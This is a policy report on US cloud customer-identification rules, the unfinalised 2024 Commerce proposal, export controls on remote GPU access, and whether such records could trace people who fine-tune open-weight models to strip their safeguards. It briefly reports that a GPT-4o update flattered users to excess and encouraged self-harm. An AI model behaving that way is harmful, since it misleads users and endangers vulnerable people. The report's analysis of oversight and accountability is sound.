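# Cloud customer-identification rules and what they can reveal about who fine-tunes or runs open AI models

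## Rented GPUs, open models and customer identification

Cloud customer-identification rules are laws that require businesses renting out computers over the internet to establish who their customers are. The idea comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of the AI training those customers did. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and very large AI models. The same records might also help identify who has taken a freely downloadable AI model and trained away the behaviour its developer built in. Whether they could depends first on how people rent computers and what happens to a model after its release.

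### Renting a GPU

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that also suit the arithmetic of AI models. A leading model needs tens of thousands of them, which few organisations want to buy and house, while a person with a small job may want just one for an afternoon. Both can rent GPUs through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider owns and maintains the machines and the customer pays for processing, storage or networking and runs software of their choice.

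To rent GPUs, a customer first opens an account. Companies and others who answered a US consultation launched in 2021 told the Department of Commerce that providers collect no uniform set of data at sign-up, though they normally require an email address and a means of payment. The customer then picks a type and number of GPUs and gets a remote login to a machine, often with some standard AI software already installed. The customer decides what job to run on it, and that job is called the workload. Runpod, one of the smaller providers, gives renters full control over software, storage and networking, and advertises its machines for graphics rendering as well as AI. Charges stop when the customer shuts the machine down. Runpod bills by the second, while Lambda, another small provider, bills by the minute from start to shutdown, even if the machine sits idle. Because charges depend on time and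 hardware, a provider can bill correctly without knowing what the customer did.

The best-known companies renting out GPUs are the large general clouds, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which also run websites, databases and much other corporate computing. They serve smaller customers too. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced the rental of a machine with a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip widely used for AI, and suggested it for small and medium language models. GPU specialists, or "neoclouds", such as Lambda also rent out GPUs. RTInsights' *The State of the Neoclouds Market* (2026) contrasts their focus on GPU work for AI with the hyperscalers' broad mix of business.

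Peer-to-peer marketplaces match people who have spare GPUs with people who want to rent them. A host can be anything from a certified data centre to one person with a gaming PC. Vast.ai is one example. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparative review of GPU clouds by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, classes it as a marketplace rather than a direct provider, and criticises it for showing renters which country a machine is in but not who operates it. Runpod offers both kinds of service. Its Secure Cloud runs in commercial data centres, while its Community Cloud connects renters with individual owners of hardware. According to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, the Community Cloud no longer accepts new hosts, but customers can still rent machines from existing ones.

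A marketplace rental therefore involves two suppliers, a platform that holds the renter's account and a host that provides the hardware. Compute can also pass through a reseller, which rents it from a provider and rents it out to others, so the provider's customer is the reseller rather than the person using the compute. One of the Department of Commerce's reasons for acting was that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track who their customers are. Investigators with a legal demand for a customer's name may then find that nobody has it.

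The services above are all bare rental, in which the provider supplies a machine and the customer does the AI work. In a managed service, the provider also does much of that work. One current example is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) that the American AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. The customer writes a short program that names a downloadable model and supplies the data, and the training runs on the company's own clusters. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists scheduling, GPU allocation and the handling of saved intermediate versions among the tasks the service takes over. The customer can move from a small model to a large one by changing one string of text in the code. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that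 customers could also use Tinker to fine-tune the company's own first model, Inkling.

OpenAI is winding down the self-service platform that for years let customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the platform closed to new customers on 7 May 2026 and that even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Managed services are much better placed than companies that rent out bare GPUs to identify customers by what they do. Thinking Machines, a managed service, receives the name of the model with every job because the job cannot start without it, whereas Lambda receives only an order for a GPU. It is less clear which businesses a rule on "cloud providers" should cover. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how compute providers might help enforce AI regulation, counts any service that gives customers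 flexible use of the hardware, including some managed platforms, but excludes services that only offer access to a ready-made model. Respondents to the 2021 consultation disagreed on this point, with some asking for the widest possible definition and others for one limited to bare infrastructure.

### Open-weight models and their safeguards

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and inference is running the trained model to get outputs. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, on a comparatively small dataset, to fit the model to a particular purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives legal drafting, medical note-taking and adaptation to minority languages as examples.

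Developers choose how much access to give to their models. They can keep a model private, or let people use it through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends it requests). Some let customers fine-tune a model through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Anyone can then download, run, alter and share the model. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, so the common label "open source" is usually wrong.

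Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let researchers and companies that can't afford this build on the result. They also let users with confidential data, such as hospitals, keep it on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so these users still have capable models.

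Developers also train safeguards into their models, such as refusing dangerous requests, and intend them to persist in use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it or modifying it in other ways.

The developer of an open model will generally not know who has fine-tuned or run it. When a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through them, and the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. According to Casper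 and colleagues, that model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Once the file is on someone else's machine, the model runs without sending the developer anything to log. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that whoever holds a model's weights can alter the model, build it into something else and redistribute it without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

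A list of downloaders would not help much either, because it would mix the few people of interest with everyone else and miss anyone who got the file from a copy stored or republished elsewhere. Fine-tuning does not distinguish these people, since a minority-language project and a person removing a model's refusals both download a model and train it further.

People fine-tune and run open-weight models on their own machines or through cloud accounts. The model's developer has no log of this work, but for cloud use, the compute provider has an account for the user and may know their name.

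### An identity check borrowed from banks

Laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the American rules, which rest on the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act. A bank must have a customer identification program, assess the risk its customers pose and look more closely at the risky ones. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify and verify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must also keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces these duties. Other countries have similar rules, largely because the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues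 standards that its members write into their own law.

The Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements took a long time to work. Regulators did not enforce them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion, as customers kept their transactions below the reporting threshold. More recently, shell companies, which hide the people behind them, have been a problem for the Treasury. Complying with financial-crime rules is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

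Egan and Heim proposed something similar for compute. When they wrote, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and Microsoft had already called for a KYC scheme. Theirs would have applied only above a threshold, set at about the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2023, and they expected it to cover a handful of models. They acknowledged that it would miss some smaller models that were also dangerous. They argued that monitoring all AI computing would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, so society would have to manage those risks by other means. This early, detailed proposal for KYC in AI was therefore aimed at very large training runs and deliberately excluded people fine-tuning a downloaded model.

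In March 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that a compute provider's records could link computing to real-world actors and help investigators establish who was responsible for an incident. They compared providers with airlines, which must keep records on passengers and verify their identities. Their focus was also on the most advanced systems, but the same reasoning applies to jobs of any size, provided the record exists and someone can identify the right entry.

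The identity check itself produces only a name, checked against a document or registry and attached to an account. The provider also keeps a customer record, which typically holds an address, payment details, contacts and the IP addresses from which the customer reached the service. A bank that has verified a customer can also see the conduct the law is concerned with, because money laundering consists of payments and the bank carries them out. By contrast, a compute provider that has verified a customer equally well sees only usage, for example that the account used one GPU for five hours.

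### Five conditions

Suppose that someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards on a GPU somewhere and posts the result online under an invented name. Months later an investigator wants to know who it was. Customer records can supply the answer only if five things hold at once:

1. The job ran on a rented machine. If the person used a computer at home, or one belonging to an employer or a university, no provider has a record of it.
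2. A rule covered the provider. It also had to cover that customer, and the 2024 proposal, for one, concerned only foreign customers of American companies.
3. The identity on the account is true, in the sense that it belongs to the person who did the work and not merely to someone whose papers were in order.
4. The record distinguishes this job from the others, including the harmless fine-tuning and the graphics rendering that other customers ran on the same kind of machine for the same few hours.
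5. Someone has reason to look. A provider may hold the right name for years, and it will identify nobody until a complaint, a crime or a reporting duty leads an investigator to that account.

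## What the 2024 Commerce proposal would have recorded and reported

The proposal would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report some of those customers' AI training to the government. The two requirements came from different presidents. The identity records could help an investigator who already suspected something and knew which provider to ask. Providers would have sent the training reports without being asked, but only for the kinds of training the proposal covered.

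### Two executive orders

The identity record originated in Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The White House gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data or spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Joe Biden, who took office the day after the signing, chose not to revoke the order, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes in *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*.

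In September 2021 the Department of Commerce published an advance notice to seek views before drafting a rule, and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but some predicted that any rule would fail because the hackers it targeted would know how to avoid the checks. Many hoped that firms with good security practices could be spared the cost of compliance, while others wanted no exemptions.

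The AI part came two years later, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the department to add the training report and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Biden's message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, presented both as further steps to deal with the existing emergency over malicious cyber activity.

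That emergency shaped the whole proposal. Both orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so the rules had to be about foreign customers. They also had to be about hacking, and the department defined malicious cyber-enabled activities as unauthorised attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Someone who fine-tunes their own copy of an open model to remove its refusals attacks nobody's computer, so the fine-tuning alone would not have met that definition.

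### The customer record

Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), its procedure for collecting, checking and keeping customer identities. The process would start before an account opened, even for a free trial. The provider would first work out whether the customer, and every beneficial owner if the customer was a company, was a "US person". If any of them was not, the department wanted the provider to collect at least the following about the foreign customer or owner:

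- the full legal name or, for a business, every name it has traded under;
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction in which it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the identifier of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
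- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The department left out national identification numbers because it concluded from public feedback that checking them would place an undue burden on providers and was not needed to establish identity.

Most of these details describe the customer at sign-up, but the IP addresses accumulate for as long as the account is in use and could tie a particular session to a particular connection. A provider would not have had to record what software the customer ran, which model they loaded or whether they were doing AI work at all. Ordinary billing data would show the type of GPU and the hours used, but the proposal would not have required providers to keep it.

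For a company account, the recorded names might also not include the person who fine-tuned or ran the model. The department defined a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Four equal owners would all have been recorded, but five would each have fallen below the ownership threshold, and the provider would have had to judge who was in control. An engineer who ran the fine-tuning job would normally have met neither test. The provider would have had to look further into the individuals behind a company, including those who signed for the account, only if its usual checks failed or left it in doubt.

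After collecting this information, providers would have had to verify the customer's identity. They could have used documents, other methods or both, and the department did not prescribe which documents or methods. Each provider's procedures would have had to suit its size, its services and the risks they posed, and give it a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and other internet infrastructure businesses, objected that no provider could tell from this standard how much checking was enough.

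The proposal also did not settle whether customers could use an account before their identity was verified. One passage required verification before the account opened. Another told providers to set the terms for using an account while the checks continued, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, and to say when they would close it. The department asked the public whether it should allow such access at all. Provisional access would be a minor convenience for a company planning months of work, but it could allow a customer to finish a short fine-tuning job before the provider completed its checks.

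Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer last used or closed the account. The records would have included a copy or description of any document the provider relied on and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. Providers would have had to limit access to employees who needed the information.

Providers would have kept the records themselves and would not have sent the government a running list of names, though one stated purpose of the records was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them. Each provider would have filed a yearly certification describing the tools it used to verify identity and detect malicious activity, the number of its customers, its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts it had not verified, with the date it would shut down each account if the checks kept failing. Providers would also have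 had to report what tools they used to detect the training of a large AI model, a requirement that presupposed they had such tools.

#### Resellers and exempt providers

The department treated American resellers as providers, though they could adopt their supplier's CIP. It could not directly regulate foreign resellers, so it put the duty on their American suppliers. A supplier could do business only with foreign resellers whose CIPs met the same standard, and would have to produce a reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would have closed part of the gap that resellers create, since someone in the chain would at least have a name for the customer. But the American supplier would receive only the reseller's yearly figures and a description of its program. The foreign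 reseller would hold the customer's identity, and an American investigator might need another government's help to get it.

A provider could have obtained an exemption from all CIP requirements by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would have looked for "red flags", such as suspicious evidence of identity or unusual account activity, and responded by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. When granting exemptions, the department would have considered whether the provider joined an industry consortium for detecting abuse and whether it cooperated voluntarily with investigators. An exempt provider would still have had to report covered AI training.

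The exemption makes sense as a measure against hacking, because monitoring for attacks may do more good than collecting identity documents. But it would have made it harder to trace someone after the fact, because an exempt provider would no longer have had to hold a verified identity. The department judged that four large companies dominated the IaaS market, and large companies with their own abuse teams were probably the best placed to qualify. A few exemptions could therefore have removed a large share of all accounts from the identification rules.

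### Accounts outside the proposal

The proposal defined a "US person" as any American citizen or permanent resident, wherever they lived, any organisation formed under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A French student in Boston who rented a GPU would be a US person, as would an American renting one from Paris. The student would become a foreign customer after moving back to France. A company organised in Delaware would also be a US person, but its account would still fall under the rules if a foreign owner held a quarter of its shares.

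Once a provider had established that everybody behind an account was a US person, the rest of the regulation would no longer have applied to that account. The department's documents are inconsistent about what the provider would have collected by then. In the preamble, the explanatory essay printed before a regulation, the department described programs that collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. It also asked whether providers should have to securely delete the data on wholly American accounts. But in the regulation itself, the list of required fields applies only to a "potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner".

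If both had survived into a final rule, the regulation would normally have prevailed over the preamble. A provider would still have had to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be a US person, which means looking at some evidence of who they were, but it would have had no clear duty to keep that evidence. An American who fine-tuned an open model on an American cloud might therefore have been checked without leaving any more of a record than before.

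The proposal did not cover foreign providers or the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. Commenters in 2021 had argued that including subsidiaries would exceed the executive order, and the department agreed. A customer of an American cloud's Irish subsidiary would therefore not have been dealing with a covered provider, although the rules for foreign resellers might have applied if the subsidiary was reselling access to its parent's machines.

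The proposal does not mention peer-to-peer marketplaces. An American platform that holds renters' accounts would probably have counted as a provider. It is less clear whether the rules would have covered a GPU that belonged to a host in Warsaw, because they applied to products owned by a US person or operated in the United States. The platform could have argued that only its software was American, not the rented computer.

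### The training report

The second duty would have been to report any "covered transaction" the provider knew of. This meant any deal with a foreign customer, or for its benefit, that might lead to the training of a "large AI model" that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The provider would have had 15 days to report it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have had to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction.

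The department defined knowledge to include both certainty and an awareness that something is highly probable. Investigators may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. American export-control law uses much the same definition. A provider therefore cannot avoid having knowledge by deliberately ignoring the facts, but the definition does not explicitly require it to inspect every machine.

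The department gave four examples. In the first, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the model does not at first meet those conditions. The deal becomes reportable if changes to the training or new insights into the model's capabilities bring it within the definition partway through. In the fourth, an American company trains a model for a foreign client in a building that somebody else owns. The company must report, but the building's owner need not. All four examples involve corporations building models to order, and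 none starts from a model that is already public.

A report would have repeated most of the customer record and then described the training. The provider would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and information on training practices, including the type of AI chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished weights, and any security incident in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code. These requirements suit a company protecting a valuable new model. The proposal did not expressly require the provider to identify an existing model the customer had started from, or the data used to alter it, though the department could ask follow-up questions.

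Failing to report or to maintain a CIP would have been a violation. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Fine-tuning under the proposal

The department defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), a trade body whose members include cloud providers, warned that counting fine-tuning as training would make the rule's scope enormous. It asked the department to state that fine-tuning did not count.

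Whether a fine-tuning job was reportable would then have depended on the model. The proposal did not settle which models counted, because the department planned to publish the technical conditions for a "large AI model" later, in what it called interpretive rules. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that an American agency must invite comment on rules that create binding duties, and that a numerical threshold for who must file a report is such a rule. The objection has force because the department described its future determination as binding, and agencies are usually exempt from inviting comment only when a rule is interpretive.

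The proposed regulation contained no compute figure. Executive Order 14110 supplied an interim one, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set the conditions. Under the Federal Register text, a model qualified if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. A single H100, at roughly 10^15 operations per second, would need about 3,000 years.

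No individual fine-tuning an open model on a rented GPU comes near that amount, but the threshold could be applied either to the fine-tuning job or to the model as a whole. Suppose an open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a foreign customer fine-tunes it with another 10^20. The new job uses only a millionth of the threshold, but if the original training also counts, the model exceeded the threshold before the customer began, and any further training would count as training a large AI model.

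Some of the wording in the documents supports counting the compute behind the whole model. The executive order attaches the compute to the model, and the department wrote in its preamble that the conditions might include the compute "used to pre-train the model", meaning the original, general training that a fine-tuned copy inherits. Other details support counting only the job. The report was to state the operations used in the training run and its start and finish dates, and the interim test required an enormous cluster. Those details suit a job of that size and make little sense for one GPU rented for an afternoon. Counting only the job is the more natural reading given what the government was trying to find out, but the wording would have allowed either.

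The department could also have dropped the compute figure and based its conditions on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which it had copied from the executive order. That definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, so removing them would not have changed its status.

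The table shows how each test applies when a foreign customer runs the same small fine-tuning job through an American provider that knows what the customer is doing. The three models are invented.

| What the test looks at | Very large model, 2 × 10^26 operations | 100 billion parameters, 3 × 10^25 operations | 8 billion parameters, 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the fine-tuning job | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
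| Compute of the whole model | Reportable, if the original cluster counts | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Dual-use definition, no compute figure | Reportable if dangerous enough | Reportable if dangerous enough | Not reportable |

Even under the broadest test, the duty to report would have applied only if the provider knew that a customer's training qualified. SIIA told the department that providers normally see only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure used for a customer's model. For a small job on a bare rented machine, neither would give the provider reason to think the customer had loaded a large open model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed letting providers rely on customers' own statements about whether their training qualified. That would have made the duty workable, but it would have revealed only what customers chose to disclose.

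Managed fine-tuning services are the businesses most likely to know about a fine-tuning job, because the customer has to name the model. But their coverage under the proposal was also the most open to dispute, and some might have fallen outside it. The department's definition of an IaaS product included managed services only if the customer could run software that was "not predefined". A company that lets customers supply data to a fixed training routine could argue that its service doesn't allow this, though the argument would be weaker if customers could write more of the routine themselves.

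Running a model would not have been reportable under any of these tests. Every covered transaction involved training, and a model answering questions is not learning from data as the definition meant it. A foreign customer could have rented American GPUs for months to run, at large scale, a model whose safeguards someone else had removed. The provider would have had only the ordinary customer record and nothing to report under this part of the rule.

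### Costs and objections

The department estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure was its count of core providers, and the upper one added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a census category, though it conceded that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. It assumed that each firm would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, and that each check would take a manager 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, including overheads, that comes to $39 an account.

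The scheme would have cost industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. In the high estimate, updating the written programs would have cost slightly more than checking customers.

These figures look low for the companies that matter most. It is hard to believe that a large public cloud gains only a thousand new foreign accounts a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that over 17,000 entities fall under the census category for hosting and data processing, which is a closer match to the businesses in question. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. The coalition also cited a survey in which global banks said a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took from 31 to 210 days. Reviews that long have little in common with checking one person's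 passport before renting them a GPU, so the comparison probably overstates the burden on cloud providers.

SIIA also based its estimate on banks, which it calculated had spent about 5.2 percent of their revenue on identifying customers in 2019. It applied that share to the American IaaS industry's revenue of $48.6 billion to get $2.5 billion a year. This assumes that cloud companies would have to do as much customer identification per dollar of revenue as banks, which the proposal did not require. Neither side offered a count of the new foreign accounts that large clouds open, which would have narrowed the range considerably.

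The department had already answered part of the complaint about cost. It believed many providers collected most of the data anyway. Providers could also fit their programs to their size or apply for an exemption. The department refused to exempt small firms as a group, arguing that unregulated access to even a few of them could let attackers in.

#### Effectiveness

All three groups doubted that identity checks would work and cited a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises on communications security. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the committee's finding that the requirement "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. The committee also recommended developing best practices against abuse before considering identity checks. SIIA described the report more cautiously, saying the committee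 found it unclear at best whether the checks would be useful. The committee had little evidence either way and had heard of no rigorous studies comparing policy options that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones.

That finding was about whether fewer attacks would happen. Records that deter nobody can still help to identify careless people or rule others out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, made a narrower argument that is more damaging to this use of the records. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* questioned whether the records would be useful to investigators at all, and pointed out that cloud companies, unlike banks, generally cannot see what their customers are doing.

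The objection applies fully to searching customer records for a fine-tuning job. It applies less when an investigator already has a lead, such as an IP address and a time, and needs a matching name. The department based its argument mostly on the second situation. It wanted identifying information to be available when investigators made a legal demand, and it chose the two-year retention period for the same reason.

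ITIF also argued that a provider cannot tell foreign customers from domestic ones without making everybody prove who they are, since a foreigner could otherwise claim to be American. The department asked commenters whether the data it proposed to collect would be enough to separate the two groups, and what else providers would need. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted mass-market services, meaning those sold mainly to individuals and small businesses, exempted from the identification rules entirely. For other services, it suggested that an American IP address, an American billing address or the customer's own statement should each be enough to show that a customer is domestic. Those changes would have spared providers much of the expense, but the proposal would no longer have covered an individual renting a single GPU.

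#### Privacy

ITIF warned that hackers might attack cloud providers to steal the scanned identity documents they collected, and that customers in countries with strict privacy laws would object to the collection. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was concerned for people living under repressive governments, who may have good reason not to give their names. The department responded by restricting access to the records, suggesting encryption and leaving out national identification numbers, but these measures do not help people whose safety depends on the provider not knowing who they are. On the European Union's data protection law, the department said only that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

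The training report would have required customers' names, addresses and means of payment. SIIA objected that the Stored Communications Act protects these details by restricting what companies that store or process customers' data may give the government without legal process. It added that continuous logging of IP addresses could violate a separate law on recording devices.

The department said in one sentence that its proposal conflicted with no federal rules, and it discussed neither statute. The best available reply is in ITIF's own comments, which list the customer's consent among the exceptions to the disclosure ban. A provider could have required consent to open an account, though SIIA maintained that none of the exceptions was relevant. The problem is much smaller for the customer record, because the provider would keep it and disclose it only when the law allowed.

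#### Lost foreign business

The rules would have applied to American companies but not to their foreign competitors. SIIA expected legitimate customers to move to foreign clouds or their own hardware to avoid the paperwork and the disclosure of confidential training plans. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain data that American companies hold overseas, and European governments have cited it to justify measures against American cloud providers. ITIF thought the AI reports could become a similar justification, and it singled out France as likely to use them that way.

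In 2021 commenters made a similar prediction about the department's proposed "special measures", which would have let it block or restrict accounts from particular countries or people it linked to hacking. The department agreed to weigh the competitive damage to American providers before imposing those measures. It made no similar promise about identity checks for ordinary foreign customers, though it did offer flexible programs and exemptions.

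A company with large workloads already on an American cloud may accept the small burden of showing identification once rather than pay to move them. But someone who needs one GPU for an evening can choose another provider almost as easily as they chose the first, and if that provider is foreign, there would be no American customer record.

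## What became of the proposal and which US rules apply now

The Department of Commerce never finalized the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in an online tracker of technology regulation, lists the end of the public consultation on 29 April 2024 as the latest event and the status as still "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

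A proposed rule is not legally binding, so this one has not required any American provider to write a Customer Identification Program, verify a foreign customer or report a training run. An agency can leave a proposal pending for years before finalizing it, or end it with a notice of withdrawal. Finalizing this one in its 2024 form would be difficult because one of the two executive orders behind it has been revoked.

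Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A March 2025 notice about the national emergency over malicious cyber activity records the revocation (Federal Register, 2025). It also lists Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in 2021, among the steps presidents have taken under the emergency, and doesn't mention that order being revoked. The notice that continued the emergency a year later lists the 2021 order again (Federal Register, 2026).

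The revoked order was the source of the training-report requirement, the interim threshold of 10^26 operations and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The proposal relies on the president's emergency powers, which the department can use only as far as an order delegates them, so it would need a new order to require training reports. The 2021 order still supports identity checks on foreign account holders, but it does not require the department to finalize the rules. Its deadline was for proposing them, which the department has done.

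The surviving half of the proposal is more useful for tracing a person who fine-tuned an open model, because it would have required a customer record whatever the size of the job. A rule built on the 2021 order alone would still have a serious gap, since a foreign reseller's customers might again be unknown to anybody in the United States.

### From customers to chips

While the proposal was pending, American policy on rented compute shifted to the narrower aim of keeping advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which published the 2024 proposal, also runs American export controls, under which companies need a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau has intermittently expanded its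 controls on advanced computing since October 2022 to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models.

Those controls were written for objects that cross borders, and a customer who rents a GPU never receives the object. In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that until November 2026 export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a licence. For example, a company in Shenzhen that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could use chips located in a third country over the internet.

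Identity checks might have helped here, since a provider that knows its customers can turn some of them away. But the 2024 proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to an independent data-centre company in Malaysia. Export controls can reach that company because they apply to the hardware. The bureau claims authority over advanced chips anywhere in the world, whoever owns the data centre, if the chips are American or were made with American technology.

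In its last days, the Biden administration tried to use that reach worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set up a licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The bureau also added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, but nobody would have needed a licence to publish an open model, download it or pass on an altered copy.

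In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. At the same time, it issued guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models for others. Under this guidance, a chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who knowingly supported such training could need one too.

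This warning concerned existing law and created no general duty to identify customers. It also depended on the cloud company knowing what a model was for. A company may learn from an invoice that a customer is Chinese, but seldom that the customer's model is meant for an intelligence service.

### Customer checks for chips sold to China

A know-your-customer duty for rented compute entered US rules in January 2026, but it applies to businesses in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau. The bureau used to generally presume it would refuse them, but now considers them case by case, with conditions.

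According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The company that receives them in China or Macau must run rigorous know-your-customer procedures on its own customers and users, and keep out unauthorised third parties, especially those on American prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. BIS had cloud businesses in mind, since a Chinese data centre could buy the chips lawfully and then rent them to a company that was not allowed to buy them.

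The US government requires a cloud company in Hangzhou that buys chips under one of these licences to vet the people who rent them, but a cloud company in California has no equivalent duty to vet a stranger who rents the same chip. This difference fits the bureau's aim of excluding particular organisations, since a check mainly needs to show that the customer is not one of them. A private person who fine-tunes an open model is on no list and would pass. The company in China would hold the resulting record, and an American investigator could have great difficulty obtaining it.

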